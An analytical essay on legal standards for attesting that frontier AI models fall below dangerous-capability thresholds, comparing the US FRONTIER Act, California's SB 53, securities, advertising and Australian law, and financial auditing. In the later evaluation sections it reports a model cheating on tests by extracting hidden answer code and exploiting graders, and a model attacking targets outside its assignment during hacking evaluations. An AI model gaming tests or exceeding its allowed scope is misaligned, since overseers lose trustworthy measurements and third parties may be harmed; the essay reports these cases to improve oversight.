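| FRONTIER Act: IVO's assessment report | The Under Secretary and the developer; the public gets a redacted copy | The IVO's lead partner or an equivalent official | When the IVO knowingly makes a material misrepresentation or omission | No stated excuse |

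As worded, the rules protect a large developer most where an error could do the most harm. The government could penalize a developer for giving the wrong office address in its registration statement without proving that it knew of the mistake. If the developer published a wrong result about biological weapons, the government would have to prove knowledge. A court might still read some requirement of fault into the stricter clauses, particularly the one on misrepresentation.

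### What does the good-faith excuse add?

Section 4(e) prohibits a developer from *knowingly* making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about anything that the transparency report must cover. It then exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption seems redundant, because the prohibition covers only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, and a developer can hardly make those in good faith.

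The drafters most likely borrowed the excuse from SB 53 and added "knowingly" without working out how the two would fit together. The excuse's wording is almost identical to SB 53's. Another clause in section 4(d) refers to "the summaries described in this subsection", although the subsection describes no summaries. SB 53 does require summaries, so the phrase appears to be left over from its text.

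Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, so a judge might read the excuse as making up for the lack of a materiality test. SB 53 prohibits only *materially* false statements about a few serious subjects, whereas section 4(e) covers any inaccuracy about any required item, even the list of languages. A developer might describe a language as supported while knowing that the model makes more mistakes in it than in English. The description is not quite accurate, but a court could excuse it as an honest and reasonable simplification.

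The excuse might also help a large company when some employees know things that others don't. Suppose one engineer knows that a test ran on the wrong version of a model, but the people writing the report do not. If a court attributed the engineer's knowledge to the company, the company would have "knowingly" published a false result. It could then argue that the report's writers acted in good faith and had a sensible procedure for collecting corrections from the engineers. The court would examine the quality of the company's inquiry, much as it would under SB 53, but only after someone had shown that an employee knew the truth.

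On a narrower reading, "knowingly" might apply to making an inaccurate statement but not to conveying a false impression. A developer could then break the rule by accident, with accurate sentences that together misled readers, and the excuse would protect it if it had been careful. This reading is strained because the two verbs share one subject and one prohibition, but it would at least make the excuse necessary.

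None of these readings except the grammatical one would catch a developer that simply failed to check. The difference from SB 53 is clearest in particular cases:

| What the developer does | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully and honestly reports that the model is below a threshold; later work proves this wrong | No breach | No breach |
| Reports the same finding honestly, but never checks which version the testers used | Breach, if the error is material and the failure to check was unreasonable | No breach, on the ordinary reading |
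| Publishes a materially false risk result that it knows to be false | Breach | Breach |
| Knowingly makes a materially false claim about catastrophic risk in an interview, but not in its report | Breach | No breach |
| Knowingly exaggerates the list of supported languages | No breach, since this does not concern catastrophic risk | Breach, unless the excuse applies |

Attestation is meant to reach the careless developer in the second row. Section 4(e) would even give a company some reason not to look closely, because an unwelcome finding would give it the knowledge that the government has to prove. Under SB 53, a developer can lose its exemption by failing to look. Deleting "knowingly" from the federal clause would bring it close to California's rule and give the excuse an obvious purpose.

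A reasonableness test protects developers who make honest scientific mistakes despite taking care, as the first row shows. The bill's "knowingly" standard also protects those whose honest mistakes a careful developer would have caught. A better argument for that standard than protecting honest mistakes is that nobody has settled what a careful safety evaluation involves, so developers might not be able to tell in advance which mistakes a careful developer would catch.

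### Outsiders would sign, and officers would not

The House bill has no general objection to personal signatures. The lead auditor would sign the yearly report on whether a developer had followed its framework, certifying the results. When an IVO assessed a very large developer, its lead partner would have to certify four things:

1. The report is accurate and omits no material information.
2. The IVO was qualified to do the work.
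3. The IVO has no conflicts of interest.
4. The assessment complied with federal regulations.

The developer would then have fourteen days to describe how it was responding to the IVO's recommendations, and the lead partner would sign a further opinion on whether the response was adequate.

Nobody at the developer would sign the transparency report or the developer's response to the IVO. The registration statement comes closest to identifying a responsible person, because the company must list three contacts, including one who receives inquiries under the Act. That contact could be a junior lawyer who has never seen an evaluation. But the bill also requires the compliance auditor to assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff who carry out its framework. One of them would be an obvious signer.

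The IVO's partner would certify the accuracy of a report that rests partly on the developer's material, without the written representation from the developer that a practitioner would ordinarily get. The bill does give the IVO a right to unredacted records and access to staff, and requires it to report any material limits on its access. These powers are more useful than a signed representation when the assessor knows what to request, but a representation would help with records the assessor doesn't know exist.

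The missing signature matters most when a model is released. The developer would publish its transparency report by the day of deployment, while an IVO might assess the company only every six months. The first formal account of a new model's dangers could therefore come from the developer alone, without a named person's signature.

California's law leaves the same gap. The Assembly committee's item-by-item account of SB 53 lists no duty for an officer to sign, and the duties that Kodama and Chen quote from SB 53 and the European code fall on companies rather than named individuals. This makes good faith harder to judge, because one employee may doubt a result while another writes the summary and a third approves it. If a named officer had to sign, an investigator could examine what that person believed.

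The usefulness of a signature depends on whether the signer is judged by what she knew or by what she should reasonably have known. Under a knowledge test, a company could choose a signer who knew little about the evaluations, and her ignorance would help her. A reasonableness test would hold her responsible for what she could have learned by asking. Adding a signature line to the FRONTIER Act without changing section 4(e) would therefore produce a fairly weak attestation.

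Congress might not have to add the signature line itself. The bill would let the Under Secretary set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for developers' reports, and an Under Secretary could argue that this covers requiring a senior officer's signature. A developer might answer that a personal declaration is a new duty, not a format. Even if the Under Secretary won, a rule about formats could not remove "knowingly" from the statute.

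### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. They had earlier released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered workforce development and AI literacy as well as frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to a second committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

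The two main sponsors have since diverged. On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The most prominent change concerns state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that state rules more protective than the federal ones would survive, whereas the July bill would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

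Politico also reported plans for broader incident reporting, and for disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed that report on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and added that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so she will have a friendlier House from January, but a bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

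None of the reported changes alters the false-statement clause or requires an officer's signature. If the new version leaves both as they were in July, the survival of stricter state laws will matter a good deal for attestation, because California could keep holding developers to a reasonableness test that the federal Act lacks.

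## What does a reasonable-grounds standard require?

A reasonable-grounds standard requires the signer to believe the claim, to have looked into it, and to have a basis for it that a careful person would accept. These elements come from older laws on share offerings, advertising and company forecasts, which combine them in different ways. Most of those laws would rule out a plainly careless attestation, such as one based on a test that the company's engineers knew was faulty. They are less useful for deciding how much testing is enough when experts have not agreed.

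### From strict liability to perjury

Legislatures can choose among several standards for a signed statement, and each gives the signer a different reason to look at the evidence first.

| Standard | When the signer is liable | What she has to do before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The statement is wrong, however careful she was | Make certain, hedge the wording, or insure against being wrong |
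| Negligence | The statement is wrong and reasonable care would have revealed the error | Look for the errors that a careful person would find |
| Reasonable grounds | She did not believe the statement, did not inquire, or had too weak a basis | Investigate, record the basis, and decide whether she believes the result |
| Knowing falsehood | She knew the statement was false | Leave out what she knows to be false |
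| Perjury | She swore to a material statement that she did not believe | The same, with a criminal conviction at stake |

Under strict liability, someone who makes a false statement is liable even if she checked it carefully. In the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who states that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has already launched a sharper one, her statement is untrue, even if she hasn't heard about it. An AI company officer under this rule would probably avoid making capability claims at all. Standards based on what the officer knows, like the FRONTIER Act's, instead give her a reason not to check whether her claims are true.

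Negligence and reasonable grounds are closer together, and the Securities Act of 1933 contains an example of each. Under section 12, someone who sells securities with a misleading prospectus can escape liability by proving that he did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Read literally, this protects a seller who checked nothing if checking would not have revealed the error. Section 11, codified in the US Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, requires a defendant who relies on her own care to have actually investigated. The difference matters for AI because even careful testers may miss a dangerous ability. Under the section 12 rule, an officer who had never looked at the tests could argue that looking would not have helped.

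A reasonable-grounds rule can also work without proof that the statement was false. Under section 11, reasonable grounds are a defence that an officer needs only after an investor has shown that the document was false or misleading. In American advertising law and in Australian law on forecasts, a lack of reasonable grounds is enough to make a statement unlawful. The second approach suits dangerous capabilities better because a lack of grounds is easier to prove. Proving that a model had passed the CB-2 threshold might require an investigator to show it helping to design a new weapon, but the officer's file would be the main evidence needed to prove that she had no grounds for denying it.

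### The due-diligence defence in section 11

Section 11 applies to registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling securities to the American public. If one contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors, the underwriters who handled the sale, and any professional who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. All of them except the company can defend themselves by showing that they were careful.

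To establish the defence, an officer who signed has to prove that she investigated reasonably and that she then had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true and complete. The standard in the US Code is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". Someone deciding about her own savings would want more than a summary slide, but she would not have to redo the whole analysis. A signer also cannot count on being excused because she did not understand the subject. In *Escott v. BarChris*, a 1968 case under section 11, the company's president and vice-president, founders with little education, failed to establish the defence.

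The officer does not have to investigate any part of the document that rests on another expert's authority, as long as she did not believe it was untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. But the expert must have agreed to be named as having prepared or certified that part, so an officer at an AI developer could not rely on an unnamed team. She could name the head of biological testing, with that person's consent, and the head of testing would then have to prove that she had herself investigated reasonably.

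It is uncertain whether a court would accept an AI evaluator as this kind of expert. The statute covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. AI evaluation has no established accreditation that would give it that authority.

Section 11 also lets a director avoid liability for a document by resigning before it takes effect and telling both the company and the securities regulator in writing that she will not be responsible for it. A similar clause in an AI law would let a regulator learn, before a model came out, that the developer's head of safety had refused to sign the attestation.

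### When a sincere opinion misleads

A capability finding is usually an opinion, and words like Anthropic's "with some uncertainty" mark it as one. The *Omnicare* case decided how section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that payments it received from drug manufacturers were kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued under section 11, but they did not dispute that the company honestly believed what it wrote.

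The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker who says "I believe" already admits that she may be wrong. But an opinion can contain an untrue fact if the speaker does not hold it or supports it with a false claim. In Justice Kagan's example, a chief executive would do the latter if she said she believed her company's televisions were the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that the company did not have.

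But the majority also held that a sincere opinion can mislead readers by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal filing expect the company to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. If it consulted no lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence may mislead them even if the company believes it. Readers expect more checking behind a precise opinion. A chief executive who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse seems to have checked more carefully than one who believes there are enough to meet demand. Similarly, an officer who says she believes a model is below a defined threshold implies more testing than one who says she has no serious concerns about it.

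But readers cannot expect every known fact to support the opinion. The US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that does not mention one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six more senior colleagues have approved. That omission would not make the opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer later proved right. Investors also have to identify particular facts that the company left out, rather than just allege that it lacked reasonable grounds. The pension funds had identified one possible omission, a lawyer's warning that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability, and the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether leaving it out had made the opinion misleading.

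*Omnicare* is therefore mainly a rule about disclosure. A company can comply by revealing the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. If an officer wrote that she believed a model was below CB-2 based on five days of testing, and the testers had worked for five days, readers would have little ground to complain that she had misled them, though they might still think five days was far too short.

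This rule gives companies good reason to present their claims as opinions. In Bloomberg Law's *Treat Risk Disclosures as Opinions to Clean Up Fraud Challenges* (2025), Michael Kahn, a litigation partner at Gibson Dunn, suggests that companies consider labelling the risk disclosures in their securities filings as opinions. If AI developers did the same with safety findings, an investigator could seldom prove the findings themselves untrue, and most of the dispute would be about their basis.

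### Evidence before the claim

Advertising law goes further and requires advertisers to have a basis for their claims. In its policy on substantiating advertising claims, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) told advertisers that an objective claim about a product implies a reasonable basis, which they must have and rely on before the advertisement appears. An advertiser that makes an unsupported claim breaks the law even if someone later proves the claim true.

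If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have that support. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much support the advertiser needs. Its policy covers advertising, so it would apply most clearly to a safety claim that a developer used to sell its model. The factors could still guide any attestation law.

| Factor | Applied to a finding that a model is below CB-2 |
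|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific technical finding that readers cannot check for themselves |
| Product | A general-purpose system that many people may use |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Help with a new weapon, which could kill people who never used the model |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Researchers and customers can use a capable model with fewer restrictions |
| Cost of obtaining evidence | Modest beside a large developer's budget, though longer tests delay release |
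| Amount of evidence that experts think reasonable | Unsettled |

Most of these factors favour a demanding standard. The benefits of a true claim are a partial reason for a weaker one, because requiring near-certainty would keep useful models from people who could safely have them. But the possible harm is so large, and so much of it would fall on people who did not choose the product, that a few more weeks of testing would usually be easy to justify.

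An officer would also need a justification before signing, and could not have her staff assemble one after a journalist asked for it. The FTC does consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the original evidence was adequate, or how broad an order to make. But it will not let an advertiser create entirely new support to replace support that was inadequate when the claim appeared.

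### Claims about the future

Section 769C of Australia's Corporations Act treats a statement about a future matter as misleading if the person making it lacked reasonable grounds. The rule protects careful forecasters as well as their audience, since nobody can know that a forecast will come true.

The standard applies only to claims about future matters, which could exclude much of what an AI developer says. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Limited* (2020), the supermarket chain Woolworths had sold disposable plates and cutlery labelled "Biodegradable and Compostable". The consumer regulator sued under a similar provision, section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law. It argued that the label was a prediction about what would happen to the products after disposal, and that Woolworths lacked reasonable grounds for it. The court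 dismissed the regulator's appeal, holding that the label described a capability the products already had, which someone could prove or disprove on the day of sale. Because the label was true, Woolworths did not have to show what grounds it had.

A finding that a model is below CB-2 also describes a present capability, so an Australian court might treat it in the same way. But there is a reasonable argument that a developer's claim about what a determined team could get from its model is a prediction. The Federal Court of Australia distinguished features that someone can measure and prove now from claims that nobody can yet prove, and present tests may not be able to prove that a model lacks an ability. A promise that safeguards will stop users from getting weapons advice is much more obviously about the future than a capability claim. It would be safer for a statute to apply the reasonable-grounds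 standard expressly to such claims about capability.

Lawyers also disagree about whether section 769C requires the speaker to produce evidence of her grounds. Section 4 does, according to Australian Competition Law's *Misleading representations with respect to future matters*. It presumes that she had no grounds unless she produces some evidence that she did, although the other side must still prove its case in the end. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Implications of the Worley class action on forward looking statements* describes section 769C as working in the same way, but CommBar Matters' *Myer Holdings*, a note on a case about a retailer's profit forecast, reports that section 769C imposes no such burden. The CommBar Matters note is more persuasive because it contrasts the two provisions directly. For AI, the consumer-law rule in section 4 would be the better one to copy,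 since the developer holds the test records.

The company as a whole must have reasonable grounds, so it may not be enough that its senior people have heard only good news. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Crowley v Worley Limited* (2022), Worley had told investors in August 2013 that it expected its profit to rise above the previous year's $322 million. Its board had approved a budget of $352 million, but a draft compiled from its local offices that May had come to $252 million. In November Worley cut its forecast to between $260 million and $300 million, and its shares fell by about 26%. The judges allowed an investor's appeal and sent the case back for a fresh decision. They held that because the company had made the forecast, what its board knew could not settle whether the forecast had misled investors.

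### One statement, three files

Suppose an officer signs this statement: "I believe, after reasonable inquiry, that this model is below CB-2." She has one of three files in front of her.

- **The complete record** gives the version of the model, every test, the methods and time that testers used to elicit its abilities, and all the grades. It contains no sign of an unresolved problem.
- **The record with a fault** contains the same tests, but also an engineer's note that the software cut off long answers. Graders had marked the incomplete answers as failures. Nobody repaired the software and ran the tests again.
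- **The record without the dissent** looks complete, but an evaluator at the company had written a memo arguing that the model had probably passed the threshold. Her colleagues left it out of the file.

None of the four bodies of law covers this attestation directly. Applied by analogy, they would probably reach these conclusions:

| File | Section 11 | *Omnicare* | FTC policy | Section 769C, if it covers the claim |
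|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | The officer has a defence if the tests were good enough for a careful person to rely on | Not misleading if the record matches what readers would expect | A reasonable basis, if the six factors do not call for more | Reasonable grounds, on the same condition |
| Known software fault | Her defence fails unless she had good reason to think the fault did not matter | Misleading if the fault was material and she did not disclose it | No reasonable basis if the claim depends on the affected tests | No reasonable grounds unless other evidence is sufficient |
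| Missing dissent | She has a defence only if a reasonable inquiry would not have uncovered it | Misleading if the evaluator's expertise and reasons made her view important | The basis may survive, but a claim that all the evaluators agreed would not | The officer's ignorance does not settle whether the company had grounds |

The complete record does not prove that the company's tests were good. It might show that two people with no experience of elicitation spent an afternoon with the model, and a careful person would not rely on that. If the work was thorough, however, the officer would be safe under all four approaches, even if the model later proved more capable than anyone had thought.

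The company's liability under section 11 would depend more on the wording. If the document contained the unqualified statement "this model is below CB-2" and that was false, the company would have no due-diligence defence. The words "I believe" would protect both the company and the officer, provided that the belief was sincere and the document omitted nothing important about its basis.

In the case of the faulty software, it would not help the officer to say that she hadn't read the engineer's note, because a reasonable investigation would include reading the file. She needed to ask how many answers the software had cut off and whether the graders' conclusions would still hold without them. She could have had the tests repeated, or signed a narrower statement that disclosed the fault.

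An American enforcement case shows the risk of reporting a good result that other evidence contradicts. According to Jones Day's *2023 Securities Litigation Year in Review* (2024), Chembio told investors that its COVID-19 test was 100% accurate for total antibodies from eleven days after symptoms began. The securities regulator alleged that an earlier government evaluation and the company's own analysis had found that the test detected antibodies in only 75% of positive samples. Chembio settled the charges. The officer's problem is milder, because her company has lost part of its evidence that the model isn't dangerous but has no result showing that it is. Under *Omnicare*, that loss could still make her attestation misleading, since readers would assume that the tests had worked.

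If the engineers repaired the software after she signed and got the same result, the FTC could take this as a sign that the fault had made no difference, and might decide not to bring a case. A new, better kind of test would help her less, because it would not show that she had adequate evidence when she signed.

The dissenting memo is harder to judge because it was missing from the file and the officer did not know about it. Under section 11, a court would look at what she had asked. A careful officer would ask the evaluators directly whether anyone disagreed, rather than rely on their manager to tell her. She would have a good defence if she had done so and her staff had lied, but the memo's absence from the file would be a weak defence if she had asked nobody.

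Her company could not rely on her ignorance so easily, because the US Supreme Court said that investors expect an opinion to fit the information the company has, and the company had the memo. Whether omitting the memo misled readers would depend on who wrote it and why. The company would probably have to disclose a memo from the only evaluator who had worked on biological weapons, describing answers that the others had misunderstood, but probably not a new employee's general unease after six experienced colleagues had examined the same evidence and disagreed.

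The Worley decision supports holding the company responsible for more than the signing officer knows. That does not mean every employee's knowledge should count against the officer personally. An attestation law could hold the company responsible for what its evaluators knew and the officer responsible for what she could have learned by asking.

### When nobody has settled what is reasonable

The hardest case is one where a developer has fully documented its testing, but the testing may have been too weak. A court would naturally compare it with what other developers do. The US Supreme Court said that investors consider an industry's customs, and that a company can sometimes meet their expectations by relying on consistent industry practice. The advertisers' association ANA (2024) says that the amount of evidence experts think reasonable is typically the most important of the FTC's six factors.

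Common practice in frontier AI is what a handful of competing companies have chosen to do, whereas in an old profession it may reflect a good deal of experience. If all of these companies gave their testers a week, an officer could defend a week as normal. If one of them gave its testers a month, a week would become harder for all of them to defend, including that company on its later releases.

In a separate opinion in *Omnicare*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on that expert to decide how much investigation is necessary, so an honest speaker's own idea of a sufficient basis should control. On this view, an AI officer would avoid liability as long as she sincerely thought the tests adequate, even if a careful person would not. The majority instead reasoned that a company knows things about its business that outsiders cannot discover, so they reasonably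 expect its opinions to have a stronger basis. That argument is stronger for AI developers, who control access to their models and lose money while testing continues.

However, none of the four bodies of law makes industry practice decisive. Section 11's standard is that of a prudent person managing her own property, who might refuse to rely on a test that every company in the industry accepts. Under the FTC's approach, a customary week of testing could still be too little, given how much harm a mistake might cause and how little it would cost the developer to test for longer. But a judge would need enough confidence to find an entire industry careless on a technical subject, without a settled profession to support her.

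**Expert opinion** would give her some of that support. The FTC uses expert testimony to decide whether an advertiser's evidence was adequate, and experts can say that companies should do more than they currently do. They would probably agree that an officer should not rely on tests of the wrong model or on software with an unexamined fault. They would be less likely to agree on whether elicitation should last three weeks or three months, and each side could find an expert to support it. Many of the people best qualified to testify also own shares in AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues noted about potential auditors.

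In other fields, a regulator can sometimes settle such arguments. Jones Day reports that in 2023 a federal appeals court treated a company's statements about scientific studies as inherently reasonable because the US Food and Drug Administration had ultimately endorsed them. An AI developer has no comparable approval for a finding that its model is below a threshold.

**Published protocols** would give the officer something more definite to check. Before testing, the developer could publish a protocol stating which model version it would test, the minimum time for elicitation, the result that would count as passing the threshold, and the procedure for recording dissent. The officer could then ask whether the testers had followed each step, and an investigator could check her answer. The EU code recommends a minimum time with a model, which is a start on setting the elicitation time.

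A protocol helps more with the procedural claim than with the capability claim, and developers writing one together would have an incentive to make it easy to meet. An AI regulator could sensibly guard against this by following the FTC, which may consider an industry body's approval of a claim but does not treat that approval as automatic protection for the advertiser. The regulator could treat departure from a protocol as strong evidence of carelessness without treating compliance as proof of care.

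**A duty to disclose the basis** for a claim depends least on settled practice. The officer would have to state how long the testers worked, which version they used, what faults they found and whether any evaluator disagreed. Readers could then object if they thought, for example, that a week was too short. Kagan argued that such a rule would not silence companies, because they need to tell buyers about what they sell. Scalia doubted that vague warnings would ever satisfy a court, and asked whether speakers would have to write "In my highly tentative estimation?" A list of required facts would avoid much of that problem, because the officer would have to give specifics, such as the number of testing days, instead of vague qualifiers.

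Disclosure would do most to expose the software fault and the missing dissent, because the officer would have to ask about both before completing the form. It would do less about weak testing, because few readers could judge an elicitation method, especially from a redacted report. An officer could also honestly disclose that her company had tested the model for an afternoon, and then release it anyway. To prevent that, a legislature or regulator would have to set a minimum amount of testing and revise it as models and tests changed.

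## How does attesting to capability or risk differ from attesting to financial figures?

An officer who attests that a model falls below a capability threshold has much less to rely on than one who attests to revenue, who has settled rules, records that outsiders also hold, and a year that has already ended. Finance has some of the same difficulty, because people there also sign for estimates and forecasts. But a bank can estimate its loan losses from thousands of past defaults, while a developer has no such record of models that helped someone build a new weapon.

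### What supports a revenue figure

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to certify their companies' accounts. A finance chief can certify accounts showing revenue of $400 million even though she has seen almost none of the sales herself.

Accounting standards define what counts as revenue. If a customer pays in advance for two years of service, the company records the revenue gradually, as it provides the service. Its bookkeepers enter each sale twice, once as revenue and once as cash received or money owed. Anyone who invents a sale must therefore also invent a cash receipt or a debt that no customer will pay. Auditors can ask the bank to confirm the cash and customers to confirm what they owe. The revenue figure also covers a year that has ended, so later sales cannot change it.

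She also isn't promising that the total is right to the dollar. An error is *material* if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so if her company made $40 million before tax, she would worry about errors of around $2 million. Frauds still happen, but a false revenue figure usually requires several false records, and other people hold some of the true ones.

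### Finance chiefs also sign for estimates

Many figures in a company's accounts are less certain than its revenue. If the company owns shares in a private start-up, those shares have no market price, so the company's staff estimate a *fair value* from assumptions about growth and interest rates. International accounting standards require the company to disclose its method and main assumptions, and to explain how sensitive the value is to them. A reader might learn that the shares are worth $50 million if the start-up grows by 8% a year but $38 million if it grows by 5%.

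Financial reporting includes judgments about the future. Banks have to estimate losses on loans that borrowers are still repaying, and disclose how they weighed several economic scenarios. Directors have to judge, often without putting a number on it, whether their company is a *going concern*, meaning that it can stay in business for at least the next twelve months, and they have to disclose any serious doubts.

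A signature on a set of accounts has therefore never required certainty, and the law already has ways of treating honest opinions that turn out to be wrong. An AI developer could copy the disclosures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For a finding that an existing model is not dangerous, they identify three assumptions:

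1. The developer has thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real, more difficult ones.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, given enough expertise. They see no clear way to justify them for harm that a model causes by acting on its own, because it might find methods that no human tester considered. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, they want regulators to halt development.

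Banks can satisfy the first assumption more easily. A bank doesn't need to foresee every reason a borrower might stop paying, because its records include missed payments whatever the cause.

### No agreed rules for counting

Two careful people can test the same model and report very different figures, depending on how they count. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in others it submitted work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

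| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model.

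Accountants face similar choices, but they have rules for making them. When a travel site sells a hotel room for $100 and keeps $15, its revenue could be either amount. Under accounting standards, the answer depends on whether the site controlled the room before the customer got it. METR's standard method is a rule of this kind, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting an exploit as a failure makes sense in a test of honest programming but less sense for a safety claim, because breaking into the grading system is itself a worrying skill.

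METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An officer could reasonably do the same, but she would be attesting to a judgment based on several kinds of evidence. Citing the 11.3-hour figure as though it settled the question would be misleading.

The tests can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to switch from that popular coding test, which had become increasingly contaminated, to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the test. Human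 engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some faulty tasks lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions that didn't match details missing from the instructions, while others raised scores by accepting incomplete solutions. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the whole test. SWE-bench Pro measures coding, not danger, but OpenAI says that results like these inform its safety decisions.

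### Evidence that only the developer holds

A developer's test records have no equivalent of the bank's letter confirming a company's balance. The developer runs the model, stores the transcripts and usually employs the graders. If a grader misses a case where the model succeeded, nothing comparable to a creditor demanding payment will later reveal the mistake.

Outsiders can run their own tests, but the developer limits their access, as it does for auditors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often cannot verify the information they get, and have days to work instead of weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative).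 For example, if an evaluator can use only the public version, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may keep her from collecting enough results.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also differed from a bank confirmation because OpenAI could restrict what METR published. An auditor would give little weight to a bank's letter if the client could have stopped the bank from sending it. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and it didn't change METR's conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

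Honest mistakes are also harder for outsiders to find. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly, according to the card's change log. Those tests are public, so an outsider could in principle have rerun them and noticed the error, but nobody outside the company could rerun a confidential test of weapons knowledge.

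### What fifty failures can prove

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but any number of failures leaves open the possibility that the next attempt will work. Statistics can put a limit on that possibility. Suppose testers ask a model fifty times to carry out a difficult step in making a weapon, and it fails every time. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of fifty failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

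(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 5.8% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of 6%. To rule out rates above 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row.

Rates below the bound can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all fifty trials. Someone who then made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. They would still need to recognise the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones, which could take laboratory work, and the developer's monitoring might detect them first. Those obstacles affect how much risk the model poses, but they don't make the capability claim true.

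The calculation also favors the testers because it assumes the attempts were independent. If they tried five prompts ten times each, and a prompt that failed once always failed, they effectively ran five trials, and the upper bound would be 45%.

Even an accurate low rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The Astra system card reports an experiment in which the AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking challenges and watched whether it attacked targets outside the assignment. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left open whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when small changes in wording ruled it out more clearly. A tester who ran the stricter version only 50 times would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no attack.

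Finance chiefs also attest that something is absent, because signing accounts as complete implies that the company left out no large debts. Auditors look for such debts by examining payments made after the year ended and by asking the company's lawyers about claims against it. They have a good chance of finding one, because the creditor will eventually ask for payment. When testers overlook an AI model's capability, there is no equivalent of a creditor to reveal it.

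### How hard did the testers try?

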